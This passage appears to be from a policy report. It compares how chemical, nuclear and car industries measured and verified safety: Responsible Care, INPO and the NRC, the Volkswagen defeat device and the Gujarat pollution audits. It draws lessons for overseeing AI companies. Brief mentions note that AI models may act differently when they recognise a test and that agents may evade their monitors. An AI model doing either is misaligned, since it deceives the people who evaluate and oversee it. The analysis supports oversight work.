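The distributors responded with a stricter code than the manufacturers had. Their association made outside verification compulsory and expelled three companies in 1995 for refusing to take part. It later removed nine more that refused on-site inspections. The manufacturers supplied the distributors and could stop doing business with them, a much stronger sanction than disapproval at a trade association's meetings. Large customers of AI companies could make similar demands without a new law.

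### When outsiders began to verify the code

From 1994, Responsible Care members could ask for an outside review, and by July 2000 about half had done so. Nash explains that the reviewers, who included managers from other chemical companies and a member of the local community, checked whether a company had the required systems. For instance, they might confirm that it had a written plan for transport accidents, but they did not assess whether the plan would work. The company owned the report and decided who could see it.

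The association tightened the programme further after King and Lenox published their results. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King recounts that the industry resisted at first, then changed the programme's leadership, introduced third-party verification and designed a system for disciplining members that did not comply. King says, citing a federal government report, that the research had a direct role in these changes. If so, the inventory data helped bring about the disciplinary system that the code had lacked, though more than a decade after the code began.

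King also summarises later work with Lenox and Ann Terlaak, published in 2005, as evidence that members had become more likely to have environmental management systems that were reducing the generation of toxic chemicals. Such a system sets out who is responsible for environmental problems and how the company finds and corrects them. This is encouraging, but it is mainly evidence about how companies were organised and does not show that outside certification lowered their emissions.

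Gamper-Rabindran and Finger date the requirement for outside certification to 2002, and their data end in 2001, so their findings apply to the code without certification. A certified code may have worked better. Researchers could use the inventory to check, since plants inside and outside the programme still have to report.

### The 33/50 programme

In 1991 the EPA started a voluntary programme of its own. It chose 17 high-priority chemicals from the inventory and asked companies to help cut total releases and transfers of these chemicals by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995, compared with 1988. Companies could decline to join, and those that joined could decide how much to pledge, but all of them still had to report to the inventory.

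| | Toxics Release Inventory | Responsible Care before 2002 | 33/50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the measure | Congress and the EPA | Each company, within the association's codes | The EPA |
| Who took it | Each plant | Each company | Each plant, through the inventory |
| Who checked it | The EPA, to a limited extent | Nobody outside at first; optional reviews from 1994 | The EPA, to a limited extent |
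| What followed from a bad result | Bad publicity | Pressure from other members | No penalty under the programme |

The EPA's targets had numbers and dates, so anyone with the inventory could check whether industry as a whole had met them, which was not possible with a promise of "ongoing reduction".

Meeting the target did not show that the programme worked. The baseline was 1988, so reductions made before the programme began counted towards the target. Other rules also required companies to phase out two of the 17 chemicals, carbon tetrachloride and 1,1,1-trichloroethane, which damage the ozone layer. As with Responsible Care, evaluators therefore had to estimate what participants would have done without the programme.

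Khanna and Damon (1999) studied chemical companies' participation in the US Environmental Protection Agency's voluntary 33/50 Program and attributed a statistically significant fall in toxic releases between 1991 and 1993 to it. They found that companies joined partly for public recognition and partly to avoid liability and the cost of complying with mandatory rules. Participation reduced companies' immediate return on investment but improved their expected long-run profits.

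Innes and Sam (2008) also associated participation with lower pollution, and found that regulators subsequently inspected participants less often. Companies may have joined partly to get fewer inspections. That incentive exists only if regulators already inspect companies, so the voluntary programme depended partly on the compulsory system. Fewer inspections also make it harder to catch a company that joins for the lighter scrutiny and then does little. The inventory limited that risk by continuing to collect figures from both participants and non-participants.

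In their work on the chemical industry's own code, King and Lenox similarly suggest that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by informed outsiders. They mention nuclear power, where a government regulator backed an industry body. In a 2020 review of research on environmental rules, Aragón-Correa, Marcus and Vogel concluded that mandatory regulation generally improves companies' environmental results, while voluntary pressure alone generally does not.

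### What a similar test of AI companies would need

Like Responsible Care, the White House accord of September 2026 sets no minimum level of performance. Its signatories also share a reputation, since a serious accident at one AI company could bring regulation or public anger on the others. This gives careful companies a reason to help careless ones, and careless ones a reason to sign.

To test whether the accord changes anything, a researcher would need comparable figures from companies that signed it and from companies that did not, such as Microsoft and Amazon. The figures would have to start before the accord could have had much effect, so every month without common reporting makes a later evaluation harder. The figures do not need to be very precise, as long as the two groups make similar errors.

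Even then, six signatories would be far too few for the statistical methods that worked with 3,606 chemical plants. Researchers would have to track, over several years, the rates of events that occur many times within each company, such as confirmed cases of agents evading their monitors. The companies would also have to count those events by a common definition. For toxic chemicals, the law provided one before the industry wrote its code.

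## Performance indicators in nuclear power

Nuclear power is probably the strongest case for letting an industry measure its own safety. Like the chemical companies that adopted Responsible Care, US utilities responded to a disaster by founding a body to raise standards. The utilities went much further, because their body inspects and grades every plant. The body also works alongside a federal regulator that collects its own figures and can close a plant.

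### How INPO inspects and ranks plants

In 1979, mechanical and emergency-response failures led to a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown* (Nilsen, 2026) reports that the health effects were very minor. But utilities realised that one company's accident could turn the public against all of them, and founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year. Membership is voluntary, yet every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs, according to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026).

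INPO reviews each reactor about every two years. Its teams include experts from other companies' plants, who know what to look for and bring ideas back to their own plants. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that about 13,000 people had taken part in the reviews and that chief executives receive the criticism in person.

INPO gives each plant a numerical grade, which it shares with the industry's leaders but not with the public. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes a closed annual session where chief executives see the plants ranked from best to worst. Secrecy probably makes plants more willing to tell reviewers about their mistakes, while a low ranking still embarrasses a chief executive in front of the people best able to judge it.

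A poor grade from INPO can cost a company money, even though INPO can't issue fines. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) explains that utilities must belong to INPO to buy a policy from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer owned by its policyholders. The insurer also uses INPO's inspections to help set premiums. If a plant doesn't improve, INPO can take the matter to the company's board. Wallace adds, in a presentation on how INPO works, that INPO's pressure can lead to changes of leadership or even a shutdown.

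### Why the pressure worked

The standard account of INPO's success is Joseph Rees's 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*. The title refers to the position of utilities after Three Mile Island, when each depended on the worst of the others to avoid another accident. That gave good operators a reason to spend time and money improving bad ones.

Performance indicators did not make bad operators listen to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Wallace notes that some members challenged INPO during its first five years, after which senior executives reviewed the organisation and gave it more authority. Trout cites a case from Rees's book in which INPO got a company's chief executive and chief operating officer removed by passing damaging information about them to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, which can revoke a plant's licence. In later work with Neil Gunningham,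 Rees argued that the industry's system also depends on a constant threat of stricter regulation.

The NRC relies on INPO in turn. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". A former NRC official said the agency has in effect delegated some of its authority over training to INPO. So the US industry's record can't show how well either body would do alone.

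### The Reactor Oversight Process

The NRC used to grade plants in a way that critics found inconsistent, subjective and opaque. In 2000 it replaced those grades with the Reactor Oversight Process, which combines performance indicators with inspections. Operators submit the indicators every quarter, and they cover areas such as unplanned shutdowns, safety equipment, emergency preparedness and radiation. There were 17 indicators when the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reactor Oversight Process* described the system.

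| | INPO | Reactor Oversight Process |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the measures | INPO, with advice from the industry | The NRC, which uses counting rules from an industry guideline |
| Who takes them | INPO staff and visiting experts | Operators for the indicators, NRC inspectors for the rest |
| Who checks them | INPO, in confidence | NRC inspectors |
| What follows from a bad result | Pressure from other executives, higher premiums | More inspections, required action and possibly a shutdown |

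One indicator counts scrams, which are sudden shutdowns of a reactor. It covers unplanned scrams that happen while the reactor is critical, meaning that it is sustaining a nuclear chain reaction:

scram rate = unplanned scrams in the past four quarters × 7,000 ÷ critical hours in the same period

The NRC uses 7,000 hours because a typical plant runs for about that long in a year. The thresholds below come from the NRC's *Inspection Manual by Cornerstone*, and the last column assumes a reactor that ran for 8,000 hours.

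| Band | Scram rate | What it means | Scrams in 8,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Up to 3.0 | No additional oversight | 0 to 3 |
| White | Above 3.0 | The NRC may increase oversight | 4 to 6 |
| Yellow | Above 6.0 | The NRC takes specific actions | 7 to 28 |
| Red | Above 25.0 | Unacceptable loss of safety margin | 29 or more |

With three scrams, the reactor's rate is 3 × 7,000 ÷ 8,000 = 2.6, which is green. A fourth scram raises the rate to 3.5, and the indicator turns white. The threshold between green and white is known in advance, unlike the unpublished "bar" that OpenAI applied to GPT-6.1 Astra.

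The Union of Concerned Scientists explains that the NRC set the threshold between green and white at a level that 95% of reactors had outperformed in the past. The NRC based the higher thresholds largely on risk. It set no yellow or red threshold for some indicators because it could not tie them directly to risk data.

A single indicator can fail to identify a less reliable reactor even when the count is accurate. If scrams occur at random, a reactor that averages one a year has about a 2% chance of having four or more in a given year. A reactor that averages two has a 14% chance, so it would still be green in about six years out of seven. The NRC therefore needs the other indicators and its inspectors, at least two of whom work permanently at each operating plant.

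The inspectors also check the operators' figures. The NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), a staff paper, reports that these checks produced very few violations or findings, and that very few of those affected how the NRC treated the plant. Scrams are hard to hide, and operators have a financial reason to avoid them. INPO's Jeff Place estimates that recovering from even a simple one costs about $10 million. That cost could also tempt an operator to delay a shutdown that safety requires, which a low scram count would not show.

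### Better results with several possible causes

The NRC staff found that scrams per year since 2020 have averaged about half the level of the first five years of the process, despite a slight recent rise. The annual number of "accident sequence precursors", meaning events or equipment faults that raise the risk of a serious accident, fell by about 60% over 25 years. The average number of indicators worse than green was 86% lower in 2015–2024 than in 2000–2014. Some reactors closed during this time, but the staff found essentially the same trends per reactor.

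The 86% figure makes the improvement look larger than it was, so the scram count and the precursors are better guides. If a reactor's average falls from one scram a year to one every two years, its chance of having four or more in a year falls by about 90%. Halving the number of scrams could therefore account for a drop of that size by itself.

The inspection findings are harder to interpret. Minor findings by NRC inspectors fell sharply between 2015 and 2020 and then rose again. NRC staff attribute this partly to the pandemic and to changes in how inspectors decided what to record. Regional offices also differed in how many minor findings they recorded, so counts from government inspections can depend on who does the inspecting.

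The staff attribute the overall improvement to changes in plant equipment, better maintenance and additional safety systems. Operators could have made these changes because of INPO, because of the NRC or because a reliable plant earns more. INPO and the NRC have both overseen every commercial plant since 2000, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members, as King and Lenox did to test Responsible Care.

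Plants were already improving before then. Camacho cites 1998 research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modelled INPO's effects and found that it led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. The blogger Devanney argues that INPO's inspectors were better than the NRC's because they were experienced plant operators. But time at full output is only an indirect measure of safety. The evidence is consistent with INPO having a large effect, but doesn't establish its size.

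### The hole at Davis-Besse

On 5 March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a cavity in the lid of its reactor vessel, the industry's most serious safety problem since Three Mile Island. Boric acid, which operators add to the cooling water to help control the reactor, had eaten into the lid. The NRC explains that the water can seep through cracks in the metal and evaporate, leaving the acid behind.

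Despite the system of indicators, inspections and peer reviews, the discovery of the degraded reactor vessel head surprised both the NRC and the industry, according to *Lessons Learned Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*. INPO keeps its grades confidential, so the public has no routine way to learn how its reviewers had rated the plant.

Two earlier cases, both in 1987, had shown that boric acid could corrode reactor lids. During a refuelling shutdown at Davis-Besse in 2000, the NRC's resident inspector was among those who saw evidence of rust and boric acid on the lid. An NRC task force concluded that the damage was preventable. It blamed the owner for not giving safety problems enough attention, and the NRC for leaving information it already had out of its assessments of the plant. It also found that the NRC, the owner and the industry had failed to follow up on experience at other reactors.

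The scram rate could miss this because corrosion doesn't cause a scram until something breaks. If an operator postpones a lid inspection that requires a shutdown, the rate even improves slightly, because the reactor runs for more hours. Another indicator tracks leaks of cooling water, but the danger at Davis-Besse came from deposits the water left behind, which can build up over several years from even a small leak.

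The plant stayed shut while the owner replaced the lid and reviewed its safety practices, and it had to meet specific conditions before restarting. The NRC staffed its task force with people who had not overseen Davis-Besse. The task force made 51 recommendations for the agency itself, and senior managers endorsed all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. The NRC was not satisfied until 2009 that the owner had fixed its organisational problems. INPO and an industry advisory group wrote *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture*, which covers how people at a plant think about safety and make decisions, much of which the indicators can't measure.

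### Fewer inspections from 2026

In March 2026 the NRC approved changes that, together with other recent and proposed cuts, reduce its routine inspection hours by 38%. For a typical site with two reactors, that means about 1,250 hours a year instead of 2,012. The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) justifies the cuts by citing the plants' improved performance and the small number of problems that some inspections find. Congress and President Trump had also told the agency to make its oversight more efficient.

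The approved plan drops the separate procedure for checking performance indicators and moves parts of it into other inspections. It also reduces the time inspectors spend on boric acid corrosion, the cause of the Davis-Besse damage. Engineering inspections now average 280 hours a year per site. The staff proposed cutting this to 175 hours a year, but the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) calls for 175 hours every three years, or about 58 a year.

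The NRC has reasons to think this is safe, since the resident inspectors will stay and the agency can increase inspections again if performance declines significantly. But plants achieved their good record while inspection hours fell by only 7% from the level set in 2000, so that record is weak evidence of how they will perform after a much larger cut. An NRC employee told Nilsen that inspectors have found significant problems that the plants had missed.

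The NRC staff had planned to improve the indicators and then cut inspections in the areas the indicators covered. They changed this plan after the industry said that the NRC already had enough plant data. The agency also suspended a planned review of whether its existing engineering inspections work, and will instead review the new ones two years after they begin.

INPO may become more important as a result, but it is having trouble recruiting new companies. Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in a federal programme for new reactor designs had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Aalo Atomics, for example, said it was too early to commit. The NRC is developing separate oversight for advanced reactors, so the recent cuts don't apply to these companies directly. Still, their example shows that an industry body can lose its near-universal membership when newcomers don't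 remember the accident that led to it.

### What frontier AI has in common with nuclear power

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls civilian nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines. AI shares, at least partly, several of the conditions that helped INPO. Most obviously, few companies are involved, so their chief executives could meet in one room and look at a ranking.

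Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, applies Rees's argument to AI companies because they also share a reputation, and proposes INPO as a model. Trout warns that some companies would still be tempted to free ride, and that a well-meaning founder who wrongly believes a system is safe could also cause a catastrophe.

Direct competition makes peer inspection harder. In 1979 most utilities sold electricity in separate territories, so a visiting engineer was unlikely to help a rival take the host's customers. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic's training methods could help OpenAI take Anthropic's customers. The Los Angeles Times' *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026), an opinion article by a member of INPO's advisory board, recognises that AI companies won't want to lend their best people or reveal their secrets, and suggests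 paying independent engineers well to do the reviews. This would protect secrets better, although the engineers would need to keep up with methods that only the companies use.

AI companies have no equivalent of the nuclear industry's shared liability either. Since 1975, US law has required every nuclear operator to help pay for a major accident at any plant, up to a limit. Trout proposes requiring AI developers to buy insurance against catastrophes, preferably from an insurer they jointly own, which could inspect them as INPO inspects utilities. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but the argument doesn't depend on that. A more serious problem is that utilities had shared liability for four years before the Three Mile Island accident but created INPO only after it.

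The largest legal difference between the two industries is that an AI developer in the United States doesn't need a licence to train or run a frontier model. INPO could call on the nuclear regulator when a company's leaders refused to change, but an AI industry body would have no such regulator. The *Los Angeles Times* article expresses doubt that the government can currently make a credible threat to intervene. The same problem would face the standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are discussing, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. When a presidential commission considered a body like INPO for offshore drilling after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, its co-chair said that any such body would be in addition to strong federal regulation, Claims Journal (2010) reported.

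AI failures are also much less well understood than reactor failures. The average US reactor is about 42 years old, and engineers can estimate how a failed pump or valve changes the risk of a meltdown. AI developers replace their models within months, and nobody can yet estimate how much a given number of blocked actions changes the risk of a catastrophe. AI companies could agree now to count the same events, but thresholds like the NRC's yellow and red would be largely guesswork.

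Sharing information about failures requires less certainty. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) concludes from nuclear power and aviation that industry bodies can help reduce AI risks. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, acknowledges that its field is still in the early stages of developing ways to share information about failures. AI companies could begin by sharing near misses like the one at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, which involved a kind of corrosion the nuclear industry had seen 15 years earlier.

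## Official emissions tests for cars and how they were beaten

The NRC keeps inspectors at working reactors, but car regulators relied mainly on testing each model before it went on sale. Governments chose the measure, wrote the test procedure and banned the sale of cars that failed, so companies had much less freedom than AI developers have now. Yet in Europe, the gap between official fuel figures and actual fuel use grew for about 15 years. In the United States, Volkswagen's diesel cars passed the government's tests but on the road emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides (NOx), which damage the lungs.

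### The European test before 2017

To sell a new model in Europe, a carmaker needed approval from a national authority. For the emissions test, a driver ran the car in a laboratory on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays still. The driver followed the New European Driving Cycle, which set the car's speed for every second. The cycle took just under 20 minutes, covered 11 kilometres at an average of 34 km/h, and reached its top speed of 120 km/h only briefly. Because the cycle was public and never changed, engineers could tune a car to do well at those speeds.

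The carmaker chose and paid the testing house. It could also choose the country where it sought approval, since approval in one EU member state was valid in all of them. A testing house known to be strict could therefore lose business to a more lenient one.

The carmaker also supplied the car, often a specially prepared prototype. Before the laboratory test, technicians let it coast on a track and recorded how quickly it slowed, so that the laboratory's rollers could reproduce air and road resistance. Hard tyres and taped-over gaps in the bodywork made the car coast further, so the rollers resisted it less. The car could start the laboratory test with a full battery, and the carmaker could declare a carbon dioxide (CO2) figure about 4% below the measured one.

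Many of these practices were legal, and their combined effect could be large. If five of them each lowered measured fuel use by 4%, the official figure would be 18% too low (0.96^5 ≈ 0.82), and the car would use 23% more fuel on the road than its maker advertised.

### Official and real fuel use

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, has tracked this difference for years. It expresses the gap as a percentage of the official figure:

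gap = (real emissions − official emissions) ÷ official emissions

CO2 emissions and fuel use are almost interchangeable, because burning a litre of petrol always produces about the same amount of CO2. The data came from fuel cards for company cars, websites where drivers log their fuel, and road tests by motoring magazines. The ICCT (2016) argues that large amounts of data reveal clear trends even though driving styles and conditions vary. That seems right, because although people who log their fuel may be unusual drivers, they would have to become steadily more unusual to explain a growing gap between official and real-world figures.

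The gap rose from 8% for cars sold in 2001 to 38% in 2014, according to the Global Fuel Economy Initiative's *ICCT*, a summary of the 2015 edition of the ICCT's *From laboratory to road*. A later edition, which covered about 1.3 million cars from 15 data sources in eight countries, put the gap at 39% in 2017. The exact numbers depend on the data, but a later recalculation also shows a large rise, from 4% in 2001 to a peak of about 37% in 2016.

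Between 2001 and 2017, the average official CO2 figure for new cars fell by 30%, from 170 to 119 grams per kilometre. Real emissions were 8% higher than the official figure in 2001 and 39% higher in 2017, so they fell by only 10%, from about 184 to 165 grams. Roughly two-thirds of the official improvement therefore did not occur in real driving.

Carmakers had strong reasons to want low official figures, because the EU adopted binding CO2 limits for new cars in 2009 and many governments taxed cars by their official emissions. The growing gap between official and real-world emissions looks like an example of Goodhart's law, although features the test ignored, such as air conditioning, probably contributed too. The gap grew much less in the United States, which the ICCT's Uwe Tietge attributes to American checks on cars already in use in CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017). The comparison is imperfect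 because the US government also adjusts laboratory results before they go on a car's label.

### Volkswagen's diesels on the road

The ICCT uncovered the Volkswagen fraud by commissioning tests of diesel cars built for American emissions limits, which were stricter than Europe's. Diesels in Europe were emitting more NOx on the road than in the laboratory, and the ICCT wanted to show European lawmakers that carmakers could do better. CAFEE, West Virginia University's emissions centre, did the tests. The ICCT requested them in November 2012, according to CAFEE's timeline (2019), under a contract worth about $69,000 (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016).

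The ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.* describes how researchers put portable instruments in three diesel cars and measured their exhaust on the road. The routes covered a variety of driving conditions in California, and one car also travelled nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State. For comparison, the team tested two of the cars on rollers at a laboratory run by the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's regulator.

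WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reports that one of the two Volkswagens tested on the road emitted 15 to 35 times as much NOx as the standard allowed, and the other emitted 5 to 20 times as much. The third car, a BMW, generally met the standard, so the routes or instruments were unlikely to explain the Volkswagens' high emissions.

The difference came from software. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, Volkswagen's engineers began designing a new diesel engine in 2006 and realised they could not meet the new NOx limits with a car that enough customers would want. They wrote software that compared the car's driving with the published test cycles. The car ran its emissions controls fully if the two matched and reduced them substantially if they didn't.

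Around 2012, parts of the exhaust system began to fail in some cars, and engineers suspected that the cars were spending too long in test mode. They changed the software so that a car started in road mode and switched to test mode only when it detected a test. They also made the software check the angle of the steering wheel, because a driver on rollers does not need to steer. Volkswagen installed the new software in cars already on the road and told regulators and customers that it would improve durability and emissions.

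The laboratory correctly measured what came out of the exhaust during the test, so more accurate instruments would not have helped. American regulators also checked cars in use, but they ran those checks on laboratory rollers too, so the software recognised them. AI models can also behave differently when they recognise a test.

### How regulators got an admission

The university's results, published in May 2014, showed that the cars polluted far more on the road but not why. According to the Department of Justice, Volkswagen employees spent about a year and a half blaming technical problems in the test results and presentations they gave regulators. CARB and its federal counterpart, the EPA, asked increasingly specific questions and tested the cars themselves. Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall in December 2014, but CARB later ran more tests and found that emissions were still too high.

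Every car sold in the United States needs an EPA certificate, so the regulators could block sales, which no university can do. The EPA and CARB then made clear that they would not approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels until the company explained the results. On 3 September 2015, Volkswagen's engineers admitted to CARB that the cars contained a "defeat device", the legal term for such software. The EPA announced the violation on 18 September. CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* put the number of cars at about 482,000, and later cases raised it to about 590,000.

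Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies, including obstruction of justice for destroying documents. It agreed to pay $2.8 billion in criminal penalties and $1.5 billion in civil penalties. Earlier settlements of up to $14.7 billion and $1 billion brought the total to about $20 billion. A grand jury also indicted six executives and employees. The company had to accept an independent monitor and test its cars with the same type of portable equipment that had exposed it.

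Outside researchers found the discrepancy cheaply, while the state had the authority to demand answers, block sales and punish the company. Europe had the outside research but little of that state authority. The ICCT (2014) combined road data from 15 diesel cars over 97 trips and 6,400 kilometres, most of it from members of the European Commission's working group on road testing. On average, the cars emitted about seven times the European NOx limit. Nobody in Europe used this kind of evidence to obtain an admission before the Americans did.

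### Repairs to the European system

Europe was already planning a better laboratory test before the scandal, but the scandal added urgency to the wider reforms.

| Weakness | Repair | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A short, gentle driving cycle and generous rules for preparing the car | A longer and faster cycle, the WLTP, for new models from September 2017 and all new cars from September 2018 | The cycle is still public and fixed |
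| Software could recognise the laboratory | Road tests with portable instruments, from 2017 | The limits apply to pollutants such as NOx, not to CO2 |
| Few checks on cars after sale | Required checks on cars in use, by manufacturers and authorities | Authorities can test only a small sample |
| No official data on real fuel use | Fuel meters in new cars, from 2021 | The results do not yet change a carmaker's CO2 score |

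The road tests were lenient at first, allowing a car to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for NOx. Even so, they made Volkswagen's trick much harder, because driving in ordinary traffic doesn't follow a published speed cycle that a car's software could recognise. Manufacturers still pay the testing houses, but since 2020 the European Commission has been able to check cars itself, order recalls across the EU and fine a company up to €30,000 per car.

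A few checks can be useful if companies can't predict them. Britain's Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) tested 33 vehicles in its 2023 programme, including cars, lorries and buses. If a regulator tested 33 of 300 car models at random each year, a model designed to cheat would have an 11% chance of being tested in any one year and about a 50% chance over six years. That might deter a company facing penalties as large as Volkswagen's, if the test could detect the cheating.

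The fuel meters, which record the total fuel a car has used and the distance it has driven, are a more direct solution for CO2. Carmakers collect the readings wirelessly or during servicing, and since 2023 member states have collected them at inspections if the owner agrees. The European Environment Agency publishes the data, and its latest set uses readings from 9.9 million cars and vans, supplied by 58 manufacturers and 22 member states. The system still relies largely on mandatory self-reporting by carmakers, but they must demonstrate the meters' accuracy when they apply for approval.

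Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?*, analysed meter data from about 8 million cars. Among cars with combustion engines, including hybrids that drivers can't plug in, the gap was 18% for those registered in 2021 and 19% for those registered in 2023. Drivers' own records on the German website Spritmonitor.de showed a smaller gap of 11 to 12%, perhaps because they include few company cars, but this gap also rose slightly. The new test therefore cut the gap to about half its peak or less, but the gap has started to grow again.

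The CO2 limits still depend on the official figures. Díaz and colleagues estimate that between 2018 and 2023 the official emissions of new cars with combustion engines, including plug-in hybrids, fell by 16%, while their real emissions fell by 1%.

### Plug-in hybrids

The gap is largest for plug-in hybrids, which have both a combustion engine and a battery that the owner can charge from a socket. The laboratory can measure a car's emissions in each mode, but it can't measure how often the owner will charge it. Regulators instead assume a share of driving on the battery, called the utility factor. LeRaffl (2026), in *Good on Paper*, a blog post on the rules, gives the formula:

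official CO2 = U × CO2 in battery mode + (1 − U) × CO2 in engine mode

U is the utility factor, the share of distance that regulators assume a plug-in hybrid drives on its battery. Suppose a car emits nothing in battery mode and 150 grams per kilometre in engine mode. If regulators assume that it runs on the battery for 80% of the distance, its official figure is 30 grams per kilometre. If it actually runs on the battery for only 20%, it emits 120. These shares are close to what the ICCT found, according to Techno-Science's *Plug-in hybrids*.

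The formula also assumes that cars with a longer electric range do more of their driving on the battery. If a bigger battery raises U from 80% to 84%, the official figure drops from 30 grams to 24. An owner who doesn't charge more often still emits 120 grams, so real emissions go from four times the official figure to five times. Something like this seems to have happened, because the ICCT found that the real electric share did not rise with range.

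| Year of registration | Official CO2 (g/km) | CO2 on the road (g/km) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 130 | 3.5 |
| 2023 | 29 | 134 | 4.6 |
| 2024 | 24 | 145 | 6.0 |

The first two rows are the ICCT's figures. The last is from *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*, published by the campaign group Transport & Environment (T&E) and based on data from meters in 220,000 cars. The two groups process the data slightly differently, but this difference is too small to explain the increase since 2023. The 2024 plug-in hybrids emitted only 14% less than conventional cars. T&E's *Still smoking* attributes the widening gap largely to heavier, more powerful models whose electric motors are too weak for them.

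Carmakers did not have to cheat to get these official CO₂ figures for plug-in hybrids, because the error is in the government's assumption about how much of their driving is electric. The EU lowered that assumed share in 2025, but the ICCT's Peter Mock says in electrive's *ICCT study finds high CO₂ emissions from modern plug-in hybrids* (2026) that the official figures are still inaccurate. For models that carmakers upgraded, T&E found that longer electric range offset three-quarters of the rise in official emissions caused by the EU's change. T&E counts this as technical progress, but much of the benefit may not occur in real driving if owners don't charge more.

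A second correction was due on 29 November 2026. In a letter that March, *Freezing of the PHEV Utility Factor under EURO 7 and EURO 6* (2026), the car industry had asked the Commission to stop it. The day before the deadline, the Commission proposed keeping the 2025 assumptions until 2030 for plug-in hybrids with an electric range of at least 80 kilometres. Potter reports in *EU Freezes Tougher Plug-In Hybrid Emissions Rules Until 2030* that the Commission wants continuity and less paperwork, and that qualifying models would move to real driving data in 2030.

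Carmakers need time to redesign cars when the rules change, but the delay is also worth a lot of money to them. The EU fines a carmaker €95 per car registered that year for every gram by which its average exceeds its target. A company that registers a million cars and exceeds its target by 5 grams owes €475 million. National officials are due to vote on the freeze on 8 December. If they approve it, carmakers will keep getting credit for electric driving, most of which doesn't happen, according to EU data.

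## Outside evaluators and who pays them

European carmakers choose and pay the companies that test their cars. AI companies likewise choose most of the outsiders who examine their models, though they don't always pay them. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, so these outside checks may be less reliable than they appear. Researchers in the Indian state of Gujarat measured how unreliable such checks were for factory pollution, then changed who hired and paid the auditors to see whether the reports would improve.

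### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 a court required Gujarat's more polluting factories to submit an audit every year, because government inspections seemed to be failing. Most factories hired private audit firms, whose staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured a fixed list of pollutants, and sent the results to the factory and the state regulator.

The regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the audits were unreliable, even though the rules looked strict. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose the right to work. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, but factories paid about 24,000 ($480) on average, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

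Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. The researchers kept the old system for about half of them, chosen at random, and made four changes for the rest:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
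- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

A 20% chance of a repeat measurement is a stronger deterrent than it sounds. If the engineers pick readings independently, there is an 89% chance that they will repeat at least one of the ten readings an auditor has invented (1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89).

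Towards the end, the engineers took readings at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit for suspended particulate matter, an air pollutant, but the engineers found that only 41% were. The auditors had placed 73% of the plants just below the limit, where a reading looks acceptable without looking too good. The engineers' measurements put 19% there.

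Across all pollutants, about 44% of the engineers' readings were above the limit, but only about 16% of the ordinary auditors' readings were. The ordinary auditors therefore left out roughly two-thirds of the violations.

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so better firms taking the better-paid work can't explain the drop. Firms still weren't fully honest under the new system, reporting 39% of particulate readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings.

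Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. For one common measure of organic pollution in water, that would be a drop of about 43 milligrams per litre, where the legal limit is 30. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system, and it falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if their readings are capped. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

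Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator saving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten. Honest audits changed factories' behavior because a government regulator was ready to act on them.

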